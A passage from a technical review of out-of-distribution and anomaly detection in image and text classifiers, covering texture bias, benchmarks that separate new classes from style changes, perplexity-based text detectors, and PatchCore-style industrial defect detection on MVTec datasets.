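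A plain average over layers avoids having to choose among them. Karmacharya and colleagues found that it performed about as well as more elaborate weightings, some of which require knowing in advance where the anomalies will appear. On the vision transformer, their averaged score reached 95.3% on textures, against 92.5% for the best of seven existing detectors. The additional layers brought almost no advantage on the new classes in NINCO, where the averaged score reached 87.3%, against 87.2% for the best existing detector.

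### Texture, shape and missed objects

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, challenged the simple assumption that late layers recognise whole objects. They used images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. The researchers showed 1,280 such images to people and networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

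The bias depended on the training data, not just the network's design. After training on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, the same network chose the shape 81% of the time. Ordinary ImageNet training does less to make a network learn shapes, because small details are often enough to identify the class. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images.

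If a network has a strong texture bias, a fox with fur like a ginger cat's might look normal in late layers as well as early ones, and a cat in a knitted jumper might look anomalous in both. Geirhos and colleagues tested classification, not anomaly detection, so their results only suggest that detectors would make these errors.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test favoured texture in networks and shape in people. The added texture covered the background as well as the object and included colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

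They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges.

| Cue reduced | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
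| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |

This evidence suggests that the older network relied mainly on local shapes and that modern training reduced this reliance. The comparison may understate the role of texture, however, because Burgert and colleagues measured that the filter left about half of the texture intact, while shuffling added artificial edges between the pieces. They also found that networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour.

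A detector that relies on local shape could still miss new objects. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the pieces of an object were in the wrong places, so it can often classify an object from its parts alone. A fox whose ears look like a cat's and whose muzzle looks like a dog's could produce familiar responses even if no training photograph combined the two.

### Evidence that late features can shift more

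Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, report a finding that seems to contradict the idea that changes in appearance fade in later layers. They studied how to keep classifiers accurate when the data change, and measured how far features move at each layer. Let d_ℓ(A, B) be the average squared distance at layer ℓ between images from set A and images from set B. Their sensitivity score is

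sens_ℓ = | 1 − d_ℓ(train, test) / d_ℓ(train, train) |,

where all images belong to the same group, such as blond men in the CelebA portraits. A score of zero means that test images are as far from the training images as those are from each other.

For groups that were rare in training, the penultimate layer had clearly higher scores than intermediate layers. Uselis and Oh report similar results for images with artificial noise and other faults. Intermediate features were also more useful for classification. When new classifiers were trained on the original CelebA training data, their accuracy on the group they classified least accurately was 82.0% using the best intermediate layer and 56.0% using the penultimate layer.

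A layer with a low sensitivity score can still be useful for detection, because an average over all features can hide a large change in one of them. For example, suppose a layer has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and a fault shifts one feature by 5. The average squared distance is 200 between two normal images and 225 between a normal and a faulty image, so the sensitivity is only 0.125. The Mahalanobis distance would still detect the fault with an AUROC of about 87%, and a detector that used only the shifted feature would make almost no errors. This could explain how early layers can be stable by Uselis and Oh's measure and still reveal noise or blur.

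The result for rare groups doesn't need such an explanation. If few men in the training portraits are blond, a blond man combines familiar features in an unusual way, and the simple picture gives no reason to expect early layers to react to that.

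## Tests that separate the two kinds

Most of the figures so far come from tests that take normal images from one dataset and anomalies from another. Two datasets usually differ in both content and style. Since 2019, researchers have built tests that change either content or style and keep the other as constant as possible.

### A detector that knows only pixel values

Ahmed and Courville showed that a very simple detector can do well on the older tests. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, separately for each colour channel, and flagged images with a low likelihood. The model describes how often each brightness occurs, but not shapes such as an ear or a wheel. On four of five standard test sets, its average precision was between 96.8% and 99.8%, which compared well with recent detectors.

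On the fifth set, patches cropped from LSUN scenes, it reached only 58.1%. Most of these patches have nearly uniform colour and texture. Their pixel values have a similar mean to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they get high likelihoods for the reason Nalisnick and colleagues had described. An equally simple measure, edge strength, reached about 87.5% on them.

Ahmed and Courville then held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, trained a network on the other nine, and tested whether a detector could find images of the tenth. The normal images and the anomalies now came from the same collection, so differences in camera, cropping and file compression helped the detector much less. The three-Gaussian model's average precision fell to 11.17%, compared with about 10% for guessing, while MSP averaged 34.92%. The classifier's score therefore contains information about new objects that the pixel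 values lack, though much less than the older tests suggested.

Results also depend on which class is held out. MSP reached 49.1% when deer were the new class but only 14.1% for automobiles, perhaps because trucks were still among the known classes. Ahmed and Courville therefore recommend holding out every class in turn. Even then, a detector could flag the surroundings instead of the object. In ImageNet, small ringneck snakes mostly appear in people's hands and race cars mostly on race tracks.

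They suspected that classifiers rely on textures and other shortcuts, so they gave the network a second task, which was to predict the orientation of a rotated image. This should encourage it to learn how the parts of an object fit together. The training loss was

ℓ = ℓ_class + λ ℓ_rotation,

and they chose λ by classification accuracy, without using any anomalies. Average precision rose from 34.92% to 40.22%, and for cats from 38.1% to 53.1%. Accuracy rose as well, from 96.03% to 96.83%.

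In another experiment, Ahmed and Courville covered a random square near the centre of each training image. Accuracy rose slightly, to 96.27%, but average precision fell to 34.41%. They take this as a warning that a network can become more accurate while learning less about what objects are. The evidence for a real decline in average precision is weak, because the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs (0.74 points).

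The rotation task helped much less with closely related classes. With six kinds of spider from ImageNet, it raised average precision from 21.2% to 22.9%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

### Building a set of new classes that looks like ImageNet

Holding out classes is easy with CIFAR-10, but most engineers start from a network already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They need anomalies from outside those classes, and the usual test sets are unreliable. *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that almost 60% of the Places test set overlaps with ImageNet in meaning, so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting those images.

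Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD in 2023 to avoid both this overlap and unwanted differences in style. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, of which ImageNet is a part, so the normal and the new images had gone through the same collection process. They then removed several groups of classes:

- The known classes, together with all broader and narrower terms. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, a known class.
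- All living things, because the hierarchy of labels mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but no link in the hierarchy shows this.
- Classes that a coarser reading of the labels would include. A network that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then only an unusual animal.
- Classes that people can't tell apart by eye from a known one, such as violas and violins.

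The last step took 20 hours of manual comparison and 6 hours of review. The final set has 31,807 images from 637 classes. The classes range from fried eggs to capacitors but include no foxes, so results on this set may not apply to unfamiliar animals.

### Renditions, an ostrich and untrained networks

Three other datasets show familiar classes with a changed appearance. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.

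Renditions might be easy to detect simply because they differ more from the training data than new objects do. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to its nearest ImageNet photograph, using a network that had trained without labels on a different collection. They sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance, computed the AUROC for each group, and fitted a straight line to each dataset:

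AUROC = α + β × distance

A higher α means that images are easier to detect for reasons other than distance. With the energy score, α was about 0.86 for renditions and 0.77 for new classes, a statistically significant difference. The difference was also significant for two newer detectors, ViM and ReAct, but not for MSP. ViM adds to the energy score a measure of how far an image's features depart from the main directions of variation in the training features. ReAct caps unusually large feature values.

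The fairness of this comparison depends on how the distances are measured. If the network used to measure them is not very sensitive to style, it places drawings closer to photographs than they look.

A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the same sensitivity. The classifier recognised the bird with almost 100% confidence, and all the detectors tested scored the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still recognised an ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still scored the picture as more familiar than 95.3% of the unknown objects. This share dropped to 83.7% with the energy score and to about 61% with ViM and ReAct, so those two detectors scored more than a third of the unknown objects as more familiar than a close-up of a known bird.

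They also ran seven detectors on networks with random, untrained filters. The AUROC was about 50% for new classes, as expected for any kind of input when a network has never seen a normal image. But the detectors ranked blurred photographs as more anomalous than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions as more normal. Random filters probably respond to the amount of fine detail in a picture, so blur and noise change the size of the responses even without training. The check shows that a low-level signal is available to these detectors before training, but not how much of it remains in the scores of a trained network.

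### New objects against familiar objects in a new style

The main comparison covers nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors, and the anomalies come from ImageNet-OOD in every column except the first. OpenImage-O is an older set of new classes that its makers selected by hand from another collection. Max cosine compares the direction of the features with that of each class's weights and ignores their length. ASH-B discards most of the feature values before computing the energy.

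| Detector | Photographs vs OpenImage-O | Photographs vs new classes | Faulty photographs vs new classes | Renditions vs new classes | Sketches vs new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Max cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
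| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

On OpenImage-O, ViM leads MSP by 4.3 points and ASH-B leads it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, whose style is closer to that of the training photographs, both leads disappear, and the best of the eight other detectors is less than one point ahead of MSP. Among the images on which the detectors disagreed most, Yang and colleagues found that ViM tended to flag those that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to flag those of text. Yang and colleagues suggest that OpenImage-O differs more from ImageNet in such ways, which would explain why ViM and ASH-B lose their advantage on ImageNet-OOD.

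All nine detectors score below 50% in each of the last two columns, where a drawn or painted example of a known class counts as normal. With the nearest-neighbour score, a sketch of a known object ranks as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one in about 74% of random pairs. If these sketches and photographs were equally common, a user who wanted only new objects flagged would get mostly drawings of familiar ones.

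These figures are for new-class detection. In failure detection, where images of new classes always count as mistakes, MSP beats the other eight detectors in every comparison. On ordinary photographs mixed with ImageNet-OOD, MSP reaches 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit.

This looks odd, because the maximum logit is slightly better at new-class detection on the same images. The explanation lies in the normal photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Let a be the share it classifies correctly, and let A_right and A_wrong be the AUROC for separating new classes from correctly and wrongly classified photographs. Then

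AUROC = a · A_right + (1 − a) · A_wrong.

A_right is 86.9% for MSP and 86.3% for the maximum logit, while A_wrong is 54.7% for MSP and 61.8% for the maximum logit. With a = 0.78, the formula gives 79.8% for MSP and 80.9% for the maximum logit, close to the averages in the table. The maximum logit's small gain therefore comes entirely from accepting more of the photographs that the classifier gets wrong, which counts against it in failure detection.

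Yang and colleagues also counted false alarms on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD. Among the correctly labelled images, MSP flagged 18% of the ordinary photographs, 42% of the renditions and 54% of the photographs with artificial faults. ViM flagged 22%, 69% and 85%.

### Outlier exposure on larger datasets

Wang and colleagues scored the two kinds of change separately in 2024 and reached similar conclusions. They took new classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which grades them as easy or hard by their similarity to the known ones. The benchmark has sets for ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft.

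In their ResNet-50 results, nearly all of the maximum logit's improvement over MSP is in detecting unfamiliar styles. On ImageNet-R, AUROC rises from 80.5% to 86.7%. On the new ImageNet classes it hardly changes, going from 80.2% to 80.3% for the easy ones and staying near 75% for the hard ones. Some changes of appearance are still hard to detect, and on photographs with artificial faults the maximum logit reaches only 67.9%, less than on new classes.

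In the same comparison, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum logit from 94.4% to 98.6% when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and six other datasets were the anomalies. But its effect was mostly negative on larger datasets, where the outliers came from either Places, a dataset of scenes, or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million photographs from the web.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Artificial faults | Renditions | New ImageNet classes, hard | New birds, hard | New aircraft, hard |
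|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 86.7% | 75.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| Outliers from Places | 61.8% | 80.5% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Outliers from YFCC15M | 64.1% | 82.0% | 72.6% | 70.3% | 66.6% |

Wang and colleagues explain the decline by the choice of outliers. In the CIFAR-10 tests these were 300,000 random images that happened to resemble the test anomalies. To measure the resemblance, they computed the average distance in feature space from each anomaly to its nearest outliers:

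D = (1 / (K·N)) Σ_i Σ_k d(z_i, z_ik)

Here N is the number of anomalies, z_i is the feature vector of anomaly i, and z_ik is the feature vector of its k-th nearest outlier. AUROC fell as D grew on both small and large datasets. This agrees with Lee and Kang's finding that a detector fitted to one set of anomalies loses much of its advantage on others. ImageNet covers so many kinds of object that there is no obvious collection of pictures resembling everything outside it.

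A network may also classify images in an unfamiliar style correctly, which makes flagging them unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a measure called outlier-aware accuracy. At a given threshold, it counts an image as handled correctly if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, or if the detector flags it and the classifier would have mislabeled it. Averaged over all thresholds, MSP scored 0.661 and the maximum logit 0.658 with ordinary training. After outlier exposure with YFCC15M, the scores were 0.623 and 0.611. As in the failure-detection results, MSP does at least as well as the newer maximum logit when the measure depends on the classifier's mistakes.

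### Grading how far an image has shifted

Every test above sorts images into normal and anomalous, but the border isn't always clear. ImageNet has a class "African elephant", and a benchmark may list "African bush elephant" as a new class. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. The paper measures how far each image lies from ImageNet in content and in style, instead of labelling it as OOD or not.

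Their measurements use CLIP, which represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers in a shared space. They wrote captions that varied the object and the style independently, such as a painting of a dog, a painting of a cat and a blurry photograph of a dog. From these they learned a matrix that transforms the numbers so that the first half changes mainly with the object and the second half mainly with the style. Because CLIP gives matching pictures and captions similar representations, the same matrix also works on pictures. To test the separation, they had CLIP classify ImageNet photographs using one half at a time. It classified 67.5% correctly with the object half and 7.3% with the style half, compared with 70.1% with all the numbers.

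Long and colleagues then sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of distance in content and eight in style, and computed each detector's AUROC for separating each group from ordinary ImageNet photographs. A detector's sensitivity is the slope of a line fitted to these results, in AUROC points per level. They repeated the test on generated pictures in 51 styles, such as pixel art and papercut, because ImageNet-21K has few strong changes of style. The table gives the signed slopes. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients as its score, and RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features before scoring.

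| Detector | ImageNet-21K, content | ImageNet-21K, style | Generated, content | Generated, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

Most detectors clearly respond to content. A slope of 5.6 means a difference of 39 points between the lowest and highest levels. GradNorm and RankFeat respond much less on ImageNet-21K, perhaps because they depend on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture. Moderate style changes make new objects slightly harder to detect, presumably because they interfere with the features that would reveal the object. In the generated pictures, where the style changes are stronger, five of the eight detectors tested find the anomalies more easily as the style becomes more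 unusual. Part of their success may come from traces left by the image generator.

This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new classes, because the two tests compare different pairs of images. Long and colleagues always compare their anomalies with ordinary photographs of known classes, while Yang and colleagues also compare new objects with drawings of known ones. For example, a detector's score might rise by 1 for each step away from the known classes in content, and by 5 when a drawing replaces a photograph. If cats are a known class, a photograph of a cat would score 0, a photograph of an object two steps away would score 2, and a drawing of a cat would score 5. The detector would find every new object among ordinary photographs, and distant ones more easily, but it would still rank the drawn cat as more anomalous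 than the photographed new object.

The slopes can't show which kind of change matters more, because levels of content and style have no common unit. The two studies agree well where they can be compared directly. MSP had an AUROC of 79.5% on the ImageNet-21K images that were further away in content and 79.8% on the hand-cleaned ImageNet-OOD. On all of ImageNet-21K, including the ambiguous elephant images, its AUROC was 68.0%.

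### Reviews, news and repeated phrases

Text offers an independent check, because language models have neither pixels nor convolutional filters. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features φ_s, which help to predict its label, and background features φ_b, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic if the label is positive or negative, and "movie" is background. If the background is independent of the label y, it cancels out of the classifier's prediction:

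p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

An ideal classifier's confidence should not change when restaurant reviews replace film reviews. The likelihood p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b) should change when either the semantic features φ_s or the background features φ_b change.

To test this, Arora and colleagues compared the MSP of a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa with the perplexity of GPT-2, an early text generator, after training both on the normal texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each word (or piece of a word) from the ones before it:

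S(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

If the model gives every word in a sentence a probability of 1/8, the sentence's perplexity is 8. The table gives AUROC for some of the pairs. In the last two pairs, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Normal texts | Anomalies | Main change | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
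| Encyclopedia, four classes | Encyclopedia, ten other classes | semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses | background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews of businesses | background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | background | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | background | 68.0% | 76.5% |

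MSP did better in both semantic tests, and perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 background tests (the exception is the last row). This matches the results for images, where pixel likelihoods separated house numbers from photographs very well, though often in the wrong direction, but barely separated the two CIFAR datasets.

Low-level clues reveal the source of a text as easily as that of an image. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, including examples of the anomalies. It reached at least 96.7% in every background test but only 72.0% on the new news topics, where MSP scored higher without any examples.

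Their background shifts are broader than sensory anomalies, since restaurant reviews differ from film reviews in meaning as well as in wording. This difference counts as background only because the classifier's task is to judge sentiment. Background shifts also don't always cause mistakes. The classifier trained on SST-2 was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, slightly more than on its own test data, so perplexity would have flagged many texts that the classifier got right. The classifier trained on SNLI, however, lost 22.6 points of accuracy on RTE, so a warning would have been useful there.

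Both scores did badly on texts written or altered to expose weaknesses in language models. One set repeats "and true is true" five times. Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity, and the AUROC for perplexity fell to 19.6%. Images of flat colour get high likelihoods for much the same reason. Both detectors were close to chance on a spelling mistake in one word, the textual counterpart of a small scratch, with AUROCs of 43.9% for perplexity and 57.7% for MSP. Perplexity detects a change in the source of a text far better than a single local fault.

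GPT-2 and RoBERTa are small by today's standards. Arora and colleagues found that a larger RoBERTa narrowed the gap on business reviews, perhaps because it had learned more about background. According to Tamang and colleagues, large language models handle mild changes of style, but their performance can drop abruptly when the language changes or the text is full of specialised jargon.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

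Newer tests control content and style more tightly. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, and put closely related classes, such as Dalmatians (known) and Great Pyrenees dogs (new), on opposite sides of the split. Nine detectors based on CLIP averaged 75.0% on this test, compared with 92.6% on the usual test sets, and the detector that ranked first on the usual sets ranked eighth here.

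Noda and colleagues then added renditions, faulty photographs and newly collected photographs to both halves, so style no longer shows whether an object is new and a detector can't raise its score by flagging drawings. The average score fell to 69.4%, and every detector lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points. Changes in appearance therefore still interfere with detecting new classes, even in models trained on a huge variety of pictures. The detectors' ranking stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.90).

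They also ran the detectors on photographs from wildlife cameras, which resemble the shelter's situation. Half of the animal species were new, and some of the cameras stood in places missing from the training data. AUROC ranged from 57.6% to 78.7%. A method that adapts CLIP with 16 labelled photographs per class raised accuracy at the new locations from 14.7% to 41.4%, but lowered AUROC from 76.4% to 71.4%. On satellite images, where the new classes were other types of building or land use, no detector exceeded an AUROC of 56.5%.

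*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps the two kinds of anomaly in separate groups. Its normal data are 314 ImageNet classes with a changed appearance. One group of anomalies contains other versions of those classes, including sketches, and the other contains ordinary photographs of the remaining 686 classes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reverses the usual direction of the test by tuning detectors on new classes and then testing whether they flag familiar classes with a changed appearance. It reports that the gains carry over. A sketch of a dalmatian would count as an anomaly in both of these tests but as normal in Noda and colleagues' test, so scores from these two tests can't be compared with scores from that one.

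*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* goes further by treating each type of fault and each new dataset as a separate family, because the remedies differ. For example, noise may require a filter, while a new class requires new labels.

For text, *Text Meets Topology* (2025) controls how far the held-out topics are in meaning from the known ones. It covers collections of linked documents, such as papers that cite each other, and uses a language model to choose which topics to hold out. These can be close to the known topics, as machine learning is to theoretical computer science, or far from them, as machine learning is from music. Close topics share vocabulary and citations, so word counts should be less useful for telling them apart.

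### Detector families compared

The table collects results for the detectors covered so far. The first three rows use CIFAR-10 as the normal data, with CIFAR-100 as the new classes and 19 artificial faults as the changed appearance. The maximum-logit row averages Wang and colleagues' results for easy and hard ImageNet classes, and their results for faults and renditions. The text rows average Arora and colleagues' results for two semantic tests and twelve background tests. All figures are AUROC except in the Mahalanobis row, which gives the share of images flagged at a single threshold. The rows use different networks and data, so small differences between them mean little.

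| Detector family | Example | New classes | Changed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel likelihood | Glow flow | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| Classifier outputs, CIFAR-10 | Energy | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| Hidden layers | Best layer, chosen using the anomalies | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| Classifier outputs, ImageNet | Maximum logit | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| Distances between final features | Mahalanobis | 75% flagged | 92% of correctly classified faulty photographs flagged (and 59% of ordinary ones) |
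| Text likelihood | Perplexity | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| Text classifier outputs | MSP | 83.9% | 67.4% |

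## Surface defects and wrong arrangements in industrial images

In factory inspection, normal and anomalous images show the same product in front of the same camera, so differences between datasets matter less than in most of the tests above. Manufacturers usually have many pictures of flawless products and few of defective ones, so a detector has to learn from the flawless pictures alone.

The two standard datasets come from the machine-vision company MVTec. MVTec AD has 5,354 images in 15 categories, such as bottles, screws, zippers, leather and wood. The training images are free of defects, and the 1,725 test images include normal and defective products. Most defects are structural anomalies such as scratches, dents and stains, which are sensory anomalies confined to part of the image. *UniSLAD* (2026) notes that the cable, capsule and transistor categories also contain logical anomalies.

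MVTec LOCO AD has 3,644 images of breakfast boxes, juice bottles, pushpins, screw bags and splicing connectors. It contains both structural and logical anomalies, but its main purpose is to test the detection of logical ones. A bag with one screw too many is a logical anomaly even if every screw in it has no defects.

### PatchCore step by step

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which is still a common baseline. It compares small patches of a test image with patches from normal images, using a network pretrained on ImageNet that needs no further training. The method has four steps:

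1. **Extract patch features.** The network, usually a WideResNet-50, processes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. PatchCore takes the outputs of the second and third of its four blocks. The second block has a grid of 28 × 28 positions, so the image gives 784 feature vectors. PatchCore enlarges the coarser grid of the third block to the same size and combines the two. It also averages each vector with its neighbours, so that it describes a slightly larger patch.
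2. **Store the normal patches.** With 250 training images, the memory holds 250 × 784 = 196,000 vectors. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives about 200,000 as typical for one product.
3. **Reduce the memory.** PatchCore keeps a small subset, sometimes only 1% of the vectors, chosen so that every original vector has a close neighbour in the subset.
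4. **Score the test image.** For each of its 784 patches, PatchCore finds the distance to the nearest stored patch. The largest of these distances is the score of the image.

In the third step, the ideal subset M_C of the full memory M would minimise the largest gap,

max_{m ∈ M} min_{n ∈ M_C} ‖m − n‖.

Finding the best subset would take too long, so PatchCore builds one greedily, repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already chosen. A random sample would contain mostly common patches and could leave out a rare but normal one, such as the corner of a label, which would then cause false alarms.

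With P(x) for the patches of image x, the score is

S(x) = max_{p ∈ P(x)} min_{m ∈ M_C} ‖p − m‖.

PatchCore then adjusts this value, raising it if the closest stored patch is itself unusual among the normal ones.

The maximum makes the score sensitive to small defects. Suppose every patch of a normal bottle is at distance 1 from the memory, and a scratch raises the distance of three patches to 5. The average over all 784 patches rises only to 1.015, but the maximum rises to 5. But a single harmless speck of dust could raise the maximum just as much.

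PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, with less than half the error of the next best method. The distances it computes between the features of each test patch and the nearest features from normal images also form a map that shows where the defect is.

### Why the middle layers work well

Roth and colleagues avoid the last block because its coarse grid loses the detail needed to find a thin scratch, and because its features are specialised for telling ImageNet classes apart, which has little to do with whether a screw thread is damaged. The earliest features are too generic, so the middle blocks are a compromise. Averaging over neighbouring positions gives each patch some context without using deeper layers.

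The choice of layer can change the result considerably. *Exploring the Importance of Pretrained Feature Extractors for Unsupervised Anomaly* (2023) applied PatchCore to a photograph of a defective screw, and the resulting defect maps varied greatly with the network and the layer. The best layer is hard to know in advance, as it is with the scores that classifiers produce at different depths.

### A cable with two blue wires

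PatchCore's formula also explains its main weakness. If every patch of a test image exactly matches a stored patch, each nearest distance is zero and so is the score, regardless of how many times each patch occurs or where. PatchCore can therefore miss a missing part when only ordinary background appears in its place, because no patch needs to look unusual.

In practice, each patch vector also contains some information about its surroundings, so a misplaced part can still produce unfamiliar edges. PaDiM, an earlier detector, compares each patch only with normal patches from the same position in the image. That could reveal a familiar part in the wrong place, but it requires all images to be well aligned. PatchCore can compare a patch with stored patches from any position, so it depends less on alignment but does not check the patch's position.

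*AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the weakness. Its detector works like PatchCore but takes its features from the vision transformer DINOv2. It cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and measures each patch's cosine distance to the nearest normal patch. The image's score is the mean of the largest 1% of these distances, which is less sensitive to a single odd patch than the maximum. With one reference image per product, this score raised AUROC on MVTec AD from 95.0% to 96.5%.

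A normal cable in MVTec AD contains three different wires. If one wire is bent, some patches have no close match in the reference image, and the detector flags them. In the "cable swap" defect, a second blue wire replaces one of the other two wires, but every patch still matches a patch of a normal cable. The detector's AUROC on this defect was 50.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which is no better than guessing.

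Despite this failure, AnomalyDINO averaged 92.7% over all cable defects with one reference image. Over all 15 categories, it reached 96.6% with one reference image, far above PatchCore's 83.4%, and 99.5% with the full training set. A detector can therefore score very well on MVTec AD while completely missing one kind of logical anomaly.

Larger networks did not always produce better features. The smallest DINOv2 model did best on MVTec AD, which mostly shows single objects. Larger ones did better on VisA, a dataset of 12 products whose images often show several objects or a more complex layout. Damm and colleagues suggest that the right level of abstraction depends on the task.

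Experiments by Damm and colleagues also show how the choice of reference images determines what counts as an anomaly. Photographs of screws in MVTec AD come from many angles, so adding rotated copies of the reference image raised AUROC for screws from 65.6% to 89.2%. For transistors, however, the rotation itself can be the defect. With rotated copies of the normal transistor in its memory, the detector missed a rotated transistor that it had detected without them.

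The opposite error occurs when the memory lacks a normal variation. If the only reference image shows a capsule with its printed text out of view, the detector may flag the text on the next capsule as a defect. More reference images largely solve this problem, but they don't help detect a swapped wire, because a normal blue wire is already in the memory.

### The best depth in a vision-language model

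Hashimoto, Nishimura and Kurokawa (2026), in *Analyzing Multi-Layer Visual Representations of Large Vision-Language Models for Anomaly Detection*, compared layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on both datasets. Its vision encoder turns an image into features, and a projector converts them into inputs for a language model. Hashimoto and colleagues left the whole model unchanged and gave features from different depths to two detectors.

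One detector was PatchCore. The other was a small network that took features averaged over the whole image. It was trained to reconstruct these features for normal images, and its score was the reconstruction error. The table gives AUROC for some of the layers.

| Source of features | MVTec AD, PatchCore | MVTec AD, reconstruction | LOCO, PatchCore | LOCO, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision layer 7 | 81.0% | 63.8% | 67.6% | 70.5% |
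| Vision layer 15 | 94.0% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Vision layer 23 | 93.5% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 76.3% |
| Vision layer 31 (last) | 82.3% | 84.8% | 67.4% | 78.7% |
| Projector | 79.4% | 85.6% | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| All of the above | 87.6% | 81.3% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| Language-model layer 13 | 81.4% | 80.7% | 68.4% | 71.7% |

On MVTec AD, PatchCore works best with a middle layer, as Roth and colleagues found for a much older kind of network. Its AUROC falls by almost 12 points from layer 15 to the last vision layer. On LOCO, its best result is 71.4%, while reconstruction with all the vision features reaches 79.9%.

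Hashimoto and colleagues infer that distances between individual patches don't capture a wrong count or layout well. They also take the LOCO result as evidence that combining several layers helps detect logical anomalies. This second inference is weaker, because the last vision layer alone reaches 78.7%, only 1.2 points less than the combination.

Averaging may explain much of the difference between the two detectors. Suppose the features of three wires are (1, 0, 0) for blue, (0, 1, 0) for brown and (0, 0, 1) for green. Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If a second blue wire replaces the green one, the average becomes (2/3, 1/3, 0), although each wire still looks normal. A small scratch affects so few patches that it barely changes the average. This would fit the results on MVTec AD, where reconstruction reaches at most 85.6%. But an average cannot reveal that two wires have swapped places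 unless the features encode position.

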